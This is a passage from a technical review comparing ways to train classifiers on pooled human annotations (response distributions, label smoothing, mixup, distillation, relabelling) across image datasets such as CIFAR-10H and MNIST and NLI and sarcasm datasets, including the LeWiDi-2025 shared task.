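In most of the comparisons so far, networks trained on response distributions did better than networks trained on official hard labels. But a response distribution differs from an official label in several ways. Its top class may correct a wrong official label. It is softer, which discourages overconfidence whatever the photograph shows. It also reflects general confusions between classes, such as people mistaking cats for dogs more often than for trucks. Asking many people about every photograph is worth the money only if their answers add something beyond these three effects.

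To find out, researchers train networks on targets that contain some of this information but not the rest. The table shows what such targets might look like for the blurred cat. (The numbers for the class average and the other classifier are invented.)

| Training target | Cat | Dog | Deer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official hard label | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| New majority label | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Label smoothing | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
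| Class average | 0.94 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Another classifier's output | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| Response distribution | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0 |

A new majority label corrects a wrong official label but is still hard, meaning it assigns all probability to one class. An image has a mode shift when people relabel it and their most common choice differs from the official label. Mode shifts affect new majority labels and response distributions equally, so if both improve a network by the same amount, the corrections explain the gain. The blurred cat has no mode shift because most people agree with its official label.

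Label smoothing takes a fixed share of the probability, $\alpha$, away from the hard label $y$ and spreads it evenly over all *K* classes:

$$t_k = (1-\alpha)\,y_k + \frac{\alpha}{K}$$

With three classes and $\alpha = 0.3$, label smoothing gives every photograph of a cat the label (0.8, 0.1, 0.1), whether the photograph is blurred or sharp. Mixup blends two training photographs pixel by pixel and blends their labels in the same proportion, so a blend of 60% cat and 40% truck gets 0.6 for cat and 0.4 for truck. Mixup labels vary from picture to picture, but a random number sets the proportion, so the variation doesn't reflect what people find hard to tell apart.

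Class averaging pools people's answers to all the cat photographs and labels each photograph with the resulting distribution. This teaches a network that cats resemble dogs, but not which particular cats do. Distillation trains a network on the probabilities that another network, the teacher, assigns to each photograph. These probabilities vary between cats, but they reflect the teacher's confusions rather than people's.

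The strictest control gives each photograph the answers that people gave to another photograph of the same class. The labels are then as soft as before and contain the same confusions, but they belong to the wrong images. Hou found that human targets beat class averages, distilled labels and labels shuffled within each class on the source test, but mostly not on an external test. Shuffling across all classes is much less informative. When Gheibi and Ghazizadeh did this with CIFAR-10H, accuracy fell to 12%, close to chance, because most images now had labels from a different class.

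### Fine-tuning targets on CIFAR-10H

Peterson and colleagues compared several of these targets in their fine-tuning experiment. The table gives the cross-entropy for one type of network, VGG, and the average over all eight. The new photographs are CIFAR-10.1 v6, 2,000 images that other researchers collected to resemble CIFAR-10. These photographs have only official labels, so the loss on them measures a network's confidence in the official class, not how closely its predictions match people's responses.

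| Fine-tuning target | VGG, held-out human responses | VGG, new photographs | Average, held-out human responses | Average, new photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard labels | 0.54 | 0.59 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| mixup | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.41 |
| Class averages | 0.42 | 0.49 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| Response distributions | 0.34 | 0.48 | 0.31 | 0.39 |
| Sampled answers | 0.35 | 0.47 | 0.31 | 0.37 |

On the human responses, class averages achieved about two thirds of the improvement that response distributions gave over hard labels, even though they consist of only ten distributions, one per class. Response distributions still consistently beat class averages, by 0.07 to 0.09 for every type of network.

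Some of that third could still come from mode shifts. If most people see a dog in a photograph officially labelled "cat", the average for the cat class still favors cat, while the photograph's own response distribution favors dog. Peterson and colleagues did not include a condition with new majority labels, which would have separated the effect of mode shifts from that of human uncertainty. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh later avoided this problem by using majority votes in their comparison.

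On the new photographs, response distributions had almost no advantage over class averages, and they did slightly worse for ResNet preact and PyramidNet. They also did worse than mixup for ResNet (0.49 compared with 0.46) and ResNet preact (0.48 compared with 0.43). Sampled answers matched mixup for ResNet and beat it for ResNet preact.

On average, mixup matched people less well than any method using human information, as Peterson and colleagues conclude. However, it did better than class averages for three of the eight types of network and worse than plain hard labels for two others. Its cross-entropy with human responses ranged from 0.36 to 0.63 across networks, compared with 0.26 to 0.35 for response distributions.

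They averaged the predictions the eight networks made before fine-tuning and scored the average directly. This did not really test distillation, because they trained no network on a teacher's output. The average scored 0.41 on the human responses, better than any of the eight networks alone but much worse than 0.31. The comparison somewhat favors the human labels, because the averaged networks had not learned from the additional 9,000 photographs.

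### Softness without human answers

Gheibi and Ghazizadeh included both label smoothing and mixup when they trained networks from scratch on CIFAR-10H:

| Training target | Accuracy | Human-choice NLL | Correlation with human entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 85.7% | 0.73 | 0.29 |
| Label smoothing | 85.9% | 0.63 | 0.21 |
| mixup | 88.2% | 0.55 | 0.25 |
| Response distribution | 86.9% | 0.51 | 0.39 |

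Mixup appears to be the best choice if accuracy is the only goal. It also achieved about 80% of the improvement in human-choice NLL. But its expected calibration error was 0.10, compared with 0.02 for response distributions, and both mixup and label smoothing gave a worse entropy correlation than majority votes did. They lowered the networks' confidence in general without training them to identify which photographs people find difficult.

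Kohli found much the same on the sentence pairs with 100 answers each, using five strengths of label smoothing from 0.05 to 0.5. The KL divergence from people's answers was 0.226 with hard labels, 0.175 with the best smoothing and 0.136 with response distributions, so smoothing alone provided more than half of the improvement. But no strength of smoothing improved the correlation between the entropy of the model's predictions and that of people's answers, which was 0.49 with hard labels and 0.45 to 0.49 with smoothing. Temperature scaling the hard-label model also left it at 0.49, while training on response distributions raised it to 0.64.

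A network that has learned the smoothed target (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) perfectly is too certain about the blurred cat, where its KL divergence from people's answers is 0.24, and not certain enough about a sharp cat that everyone recognises, where the divergence is 0.22. In Kohli's experiment, smoothing of the same strength gave a divergence of about 0.18 on both clear and ambiguous pairs. Training on response distributions gave 0.12 on the clearest third of the pairs and 0.17 on the most ambiguous third. The strongest smoothing did better on the most ambiguous third, at 0.14, but much worse on the clearest third, at 0.27.

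The results are less clear in an appendix to Collins and colleagues' work on stated probabilities. When models were tested on CIFAR-10H answers, label smoothing gave a lower loss under attack than human labels did and slightly better calibration of confidence to the most common human answer, but a worse cross-entropy. On the team's own collection of mostly disputed photographs, human labels gave the lower loss under attack. These comparisons are weak evidence because the intervals overlap, and because smoothing softened all 7,000 training labels while the human answers softened only 900.

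Temperature scaling, a simple way to soften predictions, worked well on satellite images. *Going Beyond One-Hot Encoding in Classification* (Koller, Kauermann and Zhu, 2022) used votes from ten remote-sensing experts on which type of urban area an image shows. Cross-entropy with the experts' votes was 1.38 for a network trained on majority labels and 1.21 for one trained on the vote distributions. Temperature scaling brought the majority-label network to 1.17, which is as good or better, given the variation between runs.

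Human votes still seem to have added something, because the two approaches worked best together. With both label smoothing and temperature scaling, the network reached 1.05 on vote distributions and 1.18 on majority labels. The experts voted on whole areas, which the researchers then cut into many small images. All the images from one area share the same votes, so a network can't learn from the votes which of those images are more ambiguous. Separate votes on each image might have helped more.

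Unlike label smoothing, distillation gives the student network information about individual examples. The two also affect confidence differently. According to *Knowledge Distillation ≈ Label Smoothing* (2023), learning from a larger teacher almost always makes a network more confident than ordinary training would, whereas label smoothing makes it less confident. *When Does Label Smoothing Help?* (2019) found that networks trained with label smoothing made worse teachers, even when they were more accurate themselves. Smoothing draws the examples of each class into a tight cluster, equally far from all the other clusters, so the teacher's output no longer distinguishes a dog that looks like a cat from one that doesn't.

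*Understanding and Improving Knowledge Distillation* (2020) separates two kinds of information in the teacher's outputs. One artificial teacher keeps only the real teacher's probability for the correct class of each example, and another keeps only the relationships between classes. The same could be done with human answers. A target of (0.7, 0.15, 0.15) for the blurred cat would preserve how many people got it wrong but not that they all said dog. Neither Peterson and colleagues nor Gheibi and Ghazizadeh tried this, so their results don't show which kind of information matters more.

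### Relabelling digits

*An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* (Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio, 2026) directly tests how much corrected labels contribute. For the study, people relabeled 5,530 images of digits. Somewhat more than half came from MNIST, and the rest came from Ambiguous-MNIST, a synthetic collection in which each image blends two digits and a classifier supplied the soft label.

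Participants considered each digit from 0 to 9 separately and answered yes, no or unsure. Pavlovic and colleagues chose this format because people who can tick everything that applies tend to stop at the first plausible option. The 480 annotators labelled about 70 images each, which gave about six annotations per image. Anyone who misread one of three obvious digits was excluded. (An appendix mentions 160 annotators, which is probably the number for each of the three countries involved, since the total number of annotations fits 480.)

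In the soft labels, a yes counts as 1 and an unsure as 0.5, and each person's scores are divided by their total. Someone who answers yes to 4 and unsure to 9 contributes two thirds to 4 and one third to 9. Someone who answers no to every digit contributes to an eleventh class for images that aren't digits. The average over annotators is the image's soft label, and its top class is the new majority label. Counting an unsure as a full yes gave very similar results.

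The class that annotators chose most often differed from the original label for about 3% of the MNIST digits and 33% of the synthetic ones. Annotators agreed completely on 60% of the MNIST digits but only 19% of the synthetic ones. Across all of MNIST, the most chosen class would probably differ from the label for well under 3% of digits, because Pavlovic and colleagues picked a mixture of digits that were easy, hard or unstable for a small network to classify.

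They then trained three small networks from scratch, six times each, on the original labels, the new majority labels and the soft labels. Two were plain networks with one and two hidden layers, and the third was LeNet, an early convolutional network. The table shows changes in accuracy, in percentage points, measured against the new majority labels. "Relabelling" is the effect of switching from the original labels to the new majority labels, and "softness" is the effect of then switching to soft labels with the same top class.

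| Images and network | Relabelling, unanimous | Relabelling, disputed | Softness, unanimous | Softness, disputed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, one hidden layer | +0.6 | +1.7 | +1.2 | +0.9 |
| MNIST, two hidden layers | −0.9 | −0.4 | +1.9 | +4.9 |
| MNIST, LeNet | −0.4 | −0.2 | +1.6 | +2.9 |
| Synthetic, one hidden layer | +14.0 | +1.3 | +6.0 | +4.6 |
| Synthetic, two hidden layers | +9.0 | +0.7 | +7.1 | +6.3 |
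| Synthetic, LeNet | +14.8 | +4.4 | +4.0 | +4.4 |

On MNIST, relabelling the training images made almost no difference, so mode shifts can't explain the gains from soft labels. The gains on disputed digits were statistically significant for the two stronger networks, but most of the other gains were small compared with the variation between runs. On the synthetic digits, relabelling made a large difference where annotators were unanimous, because the original label was often plainly wrong. That group has fewer than 100 test images, so each image changes the score by more than a percentage point. Soft labels added another 4 to 7 points.

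Relabelling the test images raised measured accuracy on disputed MNIST digits by about three points, whichever labels the networks had learned from. Researchers who train and test one network on old labels and another on new ones could therefore mistake the effect of better test labels for a benefit of soft training.

The match with people's answers improved much more than accuracy did. On disputed MNIST digits, LeNet's KL divergence from people's answers was 2.21 with the original labels, 1.66 with the new majority labels and 0.67 with soft labels. On the unanimous digits, it was about 0.18 with all three. On disputed synthetic digits, it was 1.61, 0.91 and 0.48, respectively.

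This experiment separates the effect of softening labels from the effect of correcting them. It doesn't show whether the softness has to come from human responses, because Pavlovic and colleagues didn't train a network on smoothed majority labels. Smoothing provided over half of the improvement in Kohli's experiment, so it might also account for a good part of the fall from 1.66 to 0.67.

They also report more direct evidence, the correlation between each network's confidence in an image's label and the share of annotators who had answered "unsure" at least once. For LeNet on MNIST, the correlation was −0.70 after training on soft labels and −0.47 after training on majority labels. Uniform smoothing shouldn't produce such a difference, because it doesn't single out the images people doubted.

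But these correlations seem to come from the training images. With majority labels, LeNet's average confidence on disputed MNIST digits was 0.96, which is hardly possible on the test digits, since it classified only 74% of them correctly. A network that has fitted its soft labels reproduces the uncertainty in them, and the entropy of those labels already had a correlation of 0.76 with the share of unsure annotators. The result therefore shows that the networks learned the uncertainty in their training labels, but not that they could recognise it in new digits.

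Soft labels also made repeated training runs more alike. Pavlovic and colleagues measured how much the networks' confidence on each image varied across the last five passes through the data in six runs. Networks trained on majority labels and on soft labels had both almost stopped changing by then, so most of the variation was between runs. On disputed images, this variation was smaller with soft labels. A possible reason is that six annotators can easily give two nearly identical digits opposite majority labels. This conflict may come out differently from run to run, whereas soft labels of 0.6 and 0.4 hardly conflict. Pavlovic and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained networks on the photographs with stated probabilities from Collins and colleagues.

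### Why the synthetic soft labels failed

The original labels of the synthetic digits were already soft, yet networks trained on them matched people less closely than networks trained on hard majority labels. The networks learned the synthetic labels well. When scored against synthetic test labels, LeNet classified 88% of the disputed digits correctly after training on synthetic labels and 59% after training on human soft labels. When scored against people's majority answers, it classified 56% correctly after training on synthetic labels and 65% after training on human soft labels.

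The labels were therefore at fault. A program made each image by blending the compressed codes of two digits and decoding the result, and a classifier trained on MNIST then supplied the label probabilities. These probabilities reflect the classifier's own decision boundaries, which it had learned mostly from clear digits. It also had no category for images that aren't digits. When a network with two hidden layers was trained on these labels, the correlation between its confidence and the annotators' doubt was only −0.10, compared with −0.72 when it was trained on human soft labels.

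People also misjudge the proportions of blended photographs. Collins, Bhatt and colleagues (2022), in *Human-in-the-Loop Mixup*, showed 81 people mixtures of two CIFAR-10 photographs, named the two classes and asked how much of each was in the picture. On average, the answers followed an S-shaped curve: people recognised even mixtures as even but overestimated the stronger class in uneven ones. Judgements of individual pictures deviated much further from the true proportions, with one even mixture of a bird and a cat judged to be 99% bird. In a small additional test, some people also gave probability to classes that weren't in the mixture.

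But replacing mixup's labels with people's average estimates didn't help. The researchers trained networks on 7,000 ordinary photographs and 2,070 mixed ones, then measured cross-entropy against CIFAR-10H answers. Cross-entropy was 1.65 with mixup's own labels and 1.78 with people's average estimates. It fell to 1.48 when the labels also took account of how confident people were in their estimates. This drop may show that human confidence is informative, but including confidence also made the labels softer, and the researchers didn't run a control with labels softened by the same amount at random.

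### Digits, small networks and human judges

The synthetic labels came from one method, so better generators might produce labels closer to people's. Pavlovic and colleagues used small networks and simple images because large networks could memorise the labels. They caution against assuming similar results on natural images, medical images or text. They also trained from scratch on about 2,000 images per collection, so their networks had more errors left to correct than fine-tuned ones would.

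Networks trained on people's answers had an advantage because they were also tested against people's answers. This matters for MNIST, where the original label usually records which digit the writer meant. If someone writes a 7 that most people read as a 1, the new majority label better predicts what readers will say but is a worse record of what the writer meant. A soft label keeps some probability on both digits. When trained on the original labels, LeNet matched them on 72.5% of disputed MNIST digits, compared with 69.8% when trained on the new majority labels and 73.7% when trained on soft labels.

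## Training on pooled judgments of text

Often nobody can settle a disagreement about a text, whereas someone may know for certain that the animal in a blurred photograph is a cat. Two careful readers can have good reasons for understanding a sentence differently, and a clearer copy of the text wouldn't help. Whether a remark is offensive may depend entirely on how people take it. With sarcasm, speakers know what they meant, but a sincere remark can still sound sarcastic. In one dataset described in *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025), Steve says "hi!" and the reply is "hi". Four people rated the reply's sarcasm on a scale from 1 to 6, giving it 1, 1, 2 and 3.

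Accuracy on such tasks usually means agreement with the majority of annotators, so a case like the distorted bear, which most people misread, can't show up in the results.

### One sentence pair, 100 answers

Lalor and colleagues used natural language inference (NLI), the task of deciding whether one sentence implies a second, contradicts it or does neither. For *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference*, Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020) collected 100 answers for each of 3,113 sentence pairs from two standard datasets, SNLI and MNLI. Kohli's experiments in the earlier sections used this collection, called ChaosNLI.

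In one pair, the first sentence describes a person gliding at sunrise with a huge parachute. In the second, the person is "falling to safety with the parachute". Fifty people answered that the first sentence implies the second, and fifty chose neutral. Anyone under an open parachute is descending and will probably land safely, but the first sentence doesn't mention danger or falling.

| Training target | Implies | Neutral | Contradicts |
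|---|---|---|---|
| Official hard label | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Five original answers | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 100 new answers | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

Suppose a classifier gives this pair the probabilities (0.90, 0.09, 0.01). Training on the 100 answers would move probability from "implies" to "neutral", while training on the official label would make the classifier more certain.

Research on text often reports the Jensen–Shannon distance, which compares both distributions with their average, $m = (p+q)/2$:

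$$D_{JS} = \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,m) + \tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,m)}$$

Unlike the KL divergence, it stays finite when the model gives zero probability to a class that someone chose. Its maximum is 0.83 with natural logarithms and 1 with base-2 logarithms, so scores from different papers aren't always comparable. The classifier above is 0.33 away from the 100 answers, while the five original answers are only 0.07 away.

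Nie and colleagues tested nine language models trained for the task on over 900,000 pairs with hard labels. The table gives the average Jensen–Shannon distance from the 100 answers.

| | SNLI pairs | MNLI pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Nine language models | 0.22–0.24 | 0.31–0.32 |
| Equal probability for every answer | 0.38 | 0.30 |
| Another 100 people | 0.06 | 0.07 |

On the MNLI pairs, every model did slightly worse than an equal split. These pairs are harder than usual because Nie and colleagues chose pairs on which only three of five earlier annotators had agreed. With 100 answers per pair, the majority changed for 25% of the SNLI pairs and 32% of the MNLI pairs. The models' predictions matched the new majority about 90% of the time where people agreed most, and only about half the time where people agreed least.

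### Fine-tuning on the counts

Zhang, Gong and Choi (2021), in *Capturing Label Distribution*, asked whether a fixed number of annotations is better used on many pairs or on fewer pairs with several answers each. They replaced 10,000 singly labelled training pairs with 1,000 ChaosNLI pairs that had ten answers each, and used the new pairs for a final round of fine-tuning. The table gives the results on 500 other MNLI pairs from ChaosNLI.

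| | KL divergence from people | Accuracy, old majority | Accuracy, new majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single labels | 0.80 | 67.0% | 60.4% |
| Single labels, temperature scaling | 0.32 | 67.0% | 60.4% |
| Fine-tuning on ten answers per pair | 0.18 | 64.6% | 69.0% |

Temperature scaling again accounts for most of the improvement in KL divergence, but it can't change which label the model ranks first. Fine-tuning did change the top label, shifting the model's predictions from the old annotators' majority towards that of the new ones. Part of the gain in accuracy may therefore come from learning how the new annotators used the three labels. Fine-tuning a model on majority votes for the same 1,000 pairs would have tested this, but Zhang and colleagues didn't do so.

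People rarely split between "implies" and "contradicts", and the smaller of the two labels' shares averaged only 0.03. Smoothing raised the model's smaller probability to 0.06, while fine-tuning on people's answers raised it to 0.04. Uniform smoothing does not account for the fact that "neutral" lies between the other two labels in meaning.

In *Embracing Ambiguity*, Meissner, Thumwanit and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned a version of BERT, a small language model, that had already been trained on NLI. They used about 36,200 further pairs with five answers each, training once on the majority labels and once on the response distributions for the same pairs, and tested both resulting models on ChaosNLI.

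| | SNLI, distance from people | SNLI, accuracy | MNLI, distance from people | MNLI, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 0.238 | 75.0% | 0.335 | 55.7% |
| Majority labels | 0.231 | 75.0% | 0.302 | 56.6% |
| Response distributions | 0.189 | 75.5% | 0.262 | 58.1% |

Training on even five answers per pair brought the model noticeably closer to people, with little change in accuracy. Meissner and colleagues then added 55,517 pairs on which a single person had rated the probability of the second sentence. They converted each rating into a distribution, so that 0.8 became 0.6 for "implies" and 0.4 for "neutral". Accuracy on the SNLI pairs fell to 64%, and the distance rose to 0.255. Many ratings were close to 0 or 1 and became nearly hard labels, although one person's near-certainty is a poor guide to how many others would agree. Removing these ratings partly reversed the effects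 on accuracy and distance.

Kohli found the same pattern with a newer model. Its predictions matched people's answers much more closely, but its accuracy rose only from 76.9% to 77.8%, which was not statistically significant. To check that the model hadn't just learned the habits of particular annotators, Kohli trained it on 80 of the 100 answers to each pair and compared its predictions for new pairs with the other 20 answers. The entropy correlation was 0.58, compared with 0.42 for the best label smoothing.

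Kohli also used 990 conversations, each of which about 70 people had judged safe or unsafe. This question has no correct answer independent of people's judgments. Training on response distributions instead of majority labels lowered the KL divergence on held-out conversations from 0.32 to 0.05 and raised the entropy correlation from 0.44 to 0.77. Kohli calls this experiment exploratory.

### The 2025 shared task

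Learning With Disagreements (LeWiDi) is a series of competitions in which teams predict annotators' answers to the same test items. The third edition, in 2025, had a track for response distributions, with four datasets:

- sarcasm: 7,036 replies, each rated from 1 to 6 by four to six people
- irony: 18,778 replies from Twitter and Reddit in nine languages, with about five yes-or-no answers each
- paraphrase: 500 pairs of questions, rated from −5 to 5 by the same four people
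- NLI: 500 MNLI pairs, labelled by the same four people, who could choose several labels

For irony and NLI, the organisers used the Manhattan distance, which adds up the absolute differences between two distributions. For a single-choice question, this is twice the total variation distance. For the rating scales, they used the Wasserstein distance, which also counts how far probability has to move. If everyone rates a reply 1, a prediction that puts all its probability on 2 scores 1, and one that puts it all on 6 scores 5. Lower scores are better on all four datasets.

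| | Sarcasm | Irony | Paraphrase | NLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random predictions | 1.54 | 0.69 | 3.35 | 0.68 |
| Most frequent distribution for every item | 1.17 | 0.52 | 3.23 | 0.60 |
| Opt-ICL | 0.75 | 0.42 | 1.20 | 0.45 |
| DeMeVa | 0.79 | 0.47 | 1.12 | 0.38 |
| twinhter | 0.84 | 0.45 | 0.98 | 0.23 |

Opt-ICL, DeMeVa and twinhter came first, second and third overall among the fifteen teams at LeWiDi-2025. Opt-ICL trained a large language model on more than 40 datasets with human disagreement, fine-tuned it on each of the four LeWiDi datasets, and put as many of an annotator's past answers as possible into the prompt. In *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025*, Ignatev, Li and colleagues (2025) put ten examples per annotator into the prompt of a large model. They also fine-tuned RoBERTa on response distributions, which worked about as well on sarcasm. twinhter fine-tuned a BERT model on pairs of a text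 and an annotator.

All three systems predicted each annotator's answer separately and then added up the predictions (see the next section for models of single annotators). This was sensible because every annotator in the test data also appeared in the training data. In the paraphrase and NLI datasets, the labels came from four known people, who also wrote explanations for them. All three systems used these explanations, and Leonardelli and colleagues think this helped. An explanation can give away an item's label, so the benefit depends on whether the systems also had access to the explanations for test items.

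Sampling noise accounts for much of the remaining distance on irony, which looks like the hardest task because the best system was only 19% better than the simple baseline. If 30% of people would call a reply ironic and five people answer, the possible shares are 0, 0.2, 0.4 and so on, so even a prediction of exactly 0.3 has an average Manhattan distance of 0.35. The winning score of 0.42 may therefore be closer to the best possible than it seems.

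Two specialised systems tied for first place, PromotionGo on irony and Uncertain Mis(Takes) on NLI. PromotionGo used no information about annotators. It translated the texts into other languages and back to get more training data, averaged several models, and used the absolute difference as its loss to match the official metric. Uncertain Mis(Takes) had a language model write 128 explanations for each item, grouped those that agreed with each other, and used the spread over the groups as a sign of ambiguity.

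### Fuzzy sets and 14 training methods

In ordinary set theory, a text either belongs to the class "offensive" or doesn't. In fuzzy set theory it can belong to a degree between 0 and 1. Kurniawan, Mistica and colleagues (2025), in *Training and Evaluating with Human Label Variation*, use the share of people who chose a class as the degree of membership. The overlap between the human and the model's degree is the smaller of the two. Averaging the total overlap over *N* texts gives their "soft accuracy":

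$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \sum_k \min(q_{ik}, p_{ik})$$

If people split evenly on the parachute and a model predicts 0.2 and 0.8, soft accuracy is 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.7. One minus the Jensen–Shannon divergence (the square of the distance, here with base-2 logarithms) is 0.93, which makes a rather poor prediction look almost perfect. Kurniawan and colleagues prove that soft accuracy is never the higher of the two.

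When a text can belong to several classes, the "soft micro F1" is twice the overlap between the human and model degrees, divided by the sum of all those degrees. The overlap is found by taking the smaller of the two degrees for each class and adding the results. Suppose 80% of lawyers assign a client's problem to neighbour disputes and 50% to tenancy law, and a model predicts 0.6 and 0.7. The overlap is 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1 and the sum of all degrees is 2.6, so the score is 2.2/2.6, or 0.85.

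For single-choice tasks, soft accuracy equals one minus the total variation distance (Baan and colleagues' DistCE), so it can also reward overconfidence when each text has few answers.

Kurniawan and colleagues compared 14 training methods on six datasets, including ChaosNLI, one on hate speech and one on misogyny in Arabic. They used models with about 100 million parameters and, for the English datasets, the 8-billion-parameter LLaMA 3. The two best methods were among the simplest. One trains on response distributions, and the other treats each person's answer as a separate training example. Each clearly beat training on majority labels in 68 of 78 combinations of dataset, model and metric. Most of the exceptions were on the small Arabic dataset or involved LLaMA and metrics based on majority labels.

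Training directly on a soft metric seldom gave better results, even when the model was evaluated on that same metric. With soft accuracy as the objective, one model learned to predict zero for every text in the hate speech dataset. Kurniawan and colleagues attribute this to the rarity of hate speech. The absolute difference makes the problem worse because the prediction that minimizes it is the median of the targets, not their mean, and the median is zero if most similar texts received no votes for hate speech.

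With LLaMA, training on separate answers worked better than training on response distributions for hate speech and ChaosNLI, although in theory both have the same expected gradient. More training steps on the response distributions didn't close the gap. Kurniawan and colleagues suggest that large models benefit from the freedom of training on one answer at a time, but they haven't tested this.

They also checked the metrics against the judgment of eighteen lawyers, who compared pairs of predictions for real legal requests and chose the more accurate one. For the small model, the lawyers' ranking of the training methods correlated almost as strongly with the ordinary F1 score (0.79) as with soft micro F1 (0.80). For LLaMA, no metric had a statistically significant correlation with the lawyers' ranking. These results only weakly support their recommendation of soft micro F1, whose main advantage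 is that it is easy to explain.

### Prompting or training a large language model

A large language model can also do these tasks without fine-tuning if the prompt asks for probabilities, but the results are poor. *Beyond Single-Point Judgment* (2025) reports that models without fine-tuning, both open and closed, typically had a KL divergence from human judgments above 2.0. On a three-way question, assigning equal probability to each answer gives a divergence of at most 1.10.

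Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SHALA-LLM*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write down probabilities closer to the distribution of human responses. For each ChaosNLI pair, the model produces several answers, and each earns a reward of one minus its Jensen–Shannon distance from that distribution. Training makes answers with above-average rewards more likely.

| | Distance from people | Accuracy |
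|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 0.375 | 60.3% |
| Reward for the majority answer | 0.477 | 69.9% |
| Reward for the response distribution | 0.192 | 73.6% |
| The same, with disputed pairs weighted more | 0.181 | 76.8% |

Rewarding the majority answer made the model more accurate but made its answers less like people's. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (Ni, Fan and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result across 60 set-ups. Models trained to reason with rewards for verifiably correct answers were worse at predicting disagreement among annotators, but asking other models to think step by step helped.

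The extra weight for disputed pairs probably isn't what produced the last row of the table. Wu and colleagues multiply all rewards for a pair by the normalised entropy of people's answers. But the training method then subtracts the average reward for that pair and divides by the standard deviation:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{s + \varepsilon}$$

Multiplying every $r_i$ by the same number multiplies the numerator and $s$ equally, so the weight cancels, except for the effect of the tiny constant $\varepsilon$. Only pairs with unanimous answers drop out, because their weight is zero. The difference could also be due to variation between runs.

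A lower average distance can hide odd predictions. On a pair about economists who had grown tired of clever analyses, people split 0.45, 0.17 and 0.38 between "implies", "neutral" and "contradicts". Before training, the model gave "contradicts" a probability of 1. After training, it gave "implies" 0.2, "neutral" 0.5 and "contradicts" 0.3. The total variation distance from people's answers fell from 0.62 to 0.33, but the model now gave the highest probability to the answer that people chose least. Giving all three answers equal probability would have produced a distance of 0.16.

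Wu and colleagues also didn't compare training with simple rescaling of the prompted model's probabilities. Lyu, Do and Pergola (2026), in *Human-Residual Steering*, made that comparison for another 7-billion-parameter model on 14 benchmarks, most of which involve rating text quality. Their own method keeps the model's weights unchanged and adds a small learned correction to its internal state at one layer.

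| | Distance from people, ChaosNLI | Average of 14 benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 0.371 | 0.565 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.220 | 0.476 |
| Dirichlet calibration | 0.214 | 0.377 |
| Learned correction | 0.198 | 0.352 |

On ChaosNLI, a single temperature achieved 87% of the learned correction's improvement. Averaged over all benchmarks, it achieved only 42%, probably because the model often gave the wrong rating the highest probability, and a temperature can't change which rating ranks highest. Dirichlet calibration, which can move probability from one rating to another, did much better. Fine-tuning the model's weights on response distributions gave the lowest average distance, 0.338, but adjusted about 88 times as many parameters as the learned correction. All these methods need human answers, and Lyu and colleagues report that their correction transfers poorly between benchmarks.

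Large models don't have a clear advantage over small ones. On the SNLI part of ChaosNLI, Wu and colleagues' model had a distance of 0.191, compared with 0.189 for Meissner and colleagues' BERT. Wu and colleagues list 0.181 for *Distributed NLI* (2021), which used human response distributions only for development and testing. On the MNLI part, Wu and colleagues' model was better than both, at 0.173. The test pairs were not identical. The models trained in these 2026 studies are small by current standards, so the results are weak evidence of how well the strongest models would do.

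### Telling errors from readings

To keep errors out of ChaosNLI, Nie and colleagues screened annotators before and during collection. New annotators had to get five easy pairs right, and 40% failed. Those who passed practised on 10 to 12 more pairs. About one in ten of their later pairs was a hidden check, chosen from pairs on which over 95% of an earlier group had agreed. Nie and colleagues blocked anyone whose accuracy on these checks fell below 75%.

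The remaining annotators got only about 92% of the checks right, so even a clear pair might collect eight mistaken answers out of 100. In one ChaosNLI pair, a woman sits on a bench wearing headphones, and the second sentence says she is listening to music. Ninety-three people chose "neutral" and seven chose "implies". Those seven may have made a mistake, or they may think that people wearing headphones are normally listening to music. Mistakes can't explain the 50/50 split on the parachute pair.

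Three of the five original annotators had also chosen "implies" for the headphones. If only 7% of people read the pair that way, this would happen about three times in 1,000. Nie and colleagues picked split votes out of some 20,000 pairs, so they were bound to find a few like this by chance. But the two groups may also have applied different standards. The new instructions defined "implies" as definitely correct, and the practice rounds corrected anyone who disagreed with the consensus. This quality control removes careless answers, but it can also teach people to abandon a defensible reading.

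Asking annotators for reasons is more informative. The four annotators of the shared task's NLI dataset wrote 1,933 explanations for their labels, then judged in a second round whether each label and its explanation made sense. A label was probably an error if the annotator who gave it later rejected it, and probably reflects a real alternative reading if other annotators also accepted it. The shared task used only the first round, so its systems earned credit for predicting labels that the annotators might later have withdrawn.

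For offensiveness, disagreement with the other annotators is a weaker test of whether a label is wrong. If four people see nothing wrong with a joke and a fifth is offended, the fifth person's label isn't an error just because the others disagree. Asking the fifth person again is a fairer test. Methods like Dawid and Skene's don't address this problem because they treat all disagreement as error.

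If nobody checks the answers for errors, a classifier learns to predict the errors along with people's real readings. With 100 answers per text, this does little harm because a few errors barely change the distribution. With five answers, an error rate of 8% gives about a third of clear texts at least one wrong vote, which can make them look as disputed as a text that one person in five really finds offensive. Dropping lone votes would remove most of these errors, but it would also remove real minority judgments.

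## Fine-tuning on one person's responses

A classifier that matches a response distribution perfectly can't predict who will give which answer. For example, 20 people might split evenly between 4 and 9 when labeling a handwritten digit. Three very different groups could produce this split. The table gives the best results any model could achieve on each.

| | Two camps | Opposite leanings | Guessing |
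|---|---|---|---|
| Ten people say 4 | always | 80% of the time | 50% of the time |
| The other ten say 4 | never | 20% of the time | 50% of the time |
| Same answer when asked again | 100% | 68% | 50% |
| Accuracy, one model for the group | 50% | 50% | 50% |
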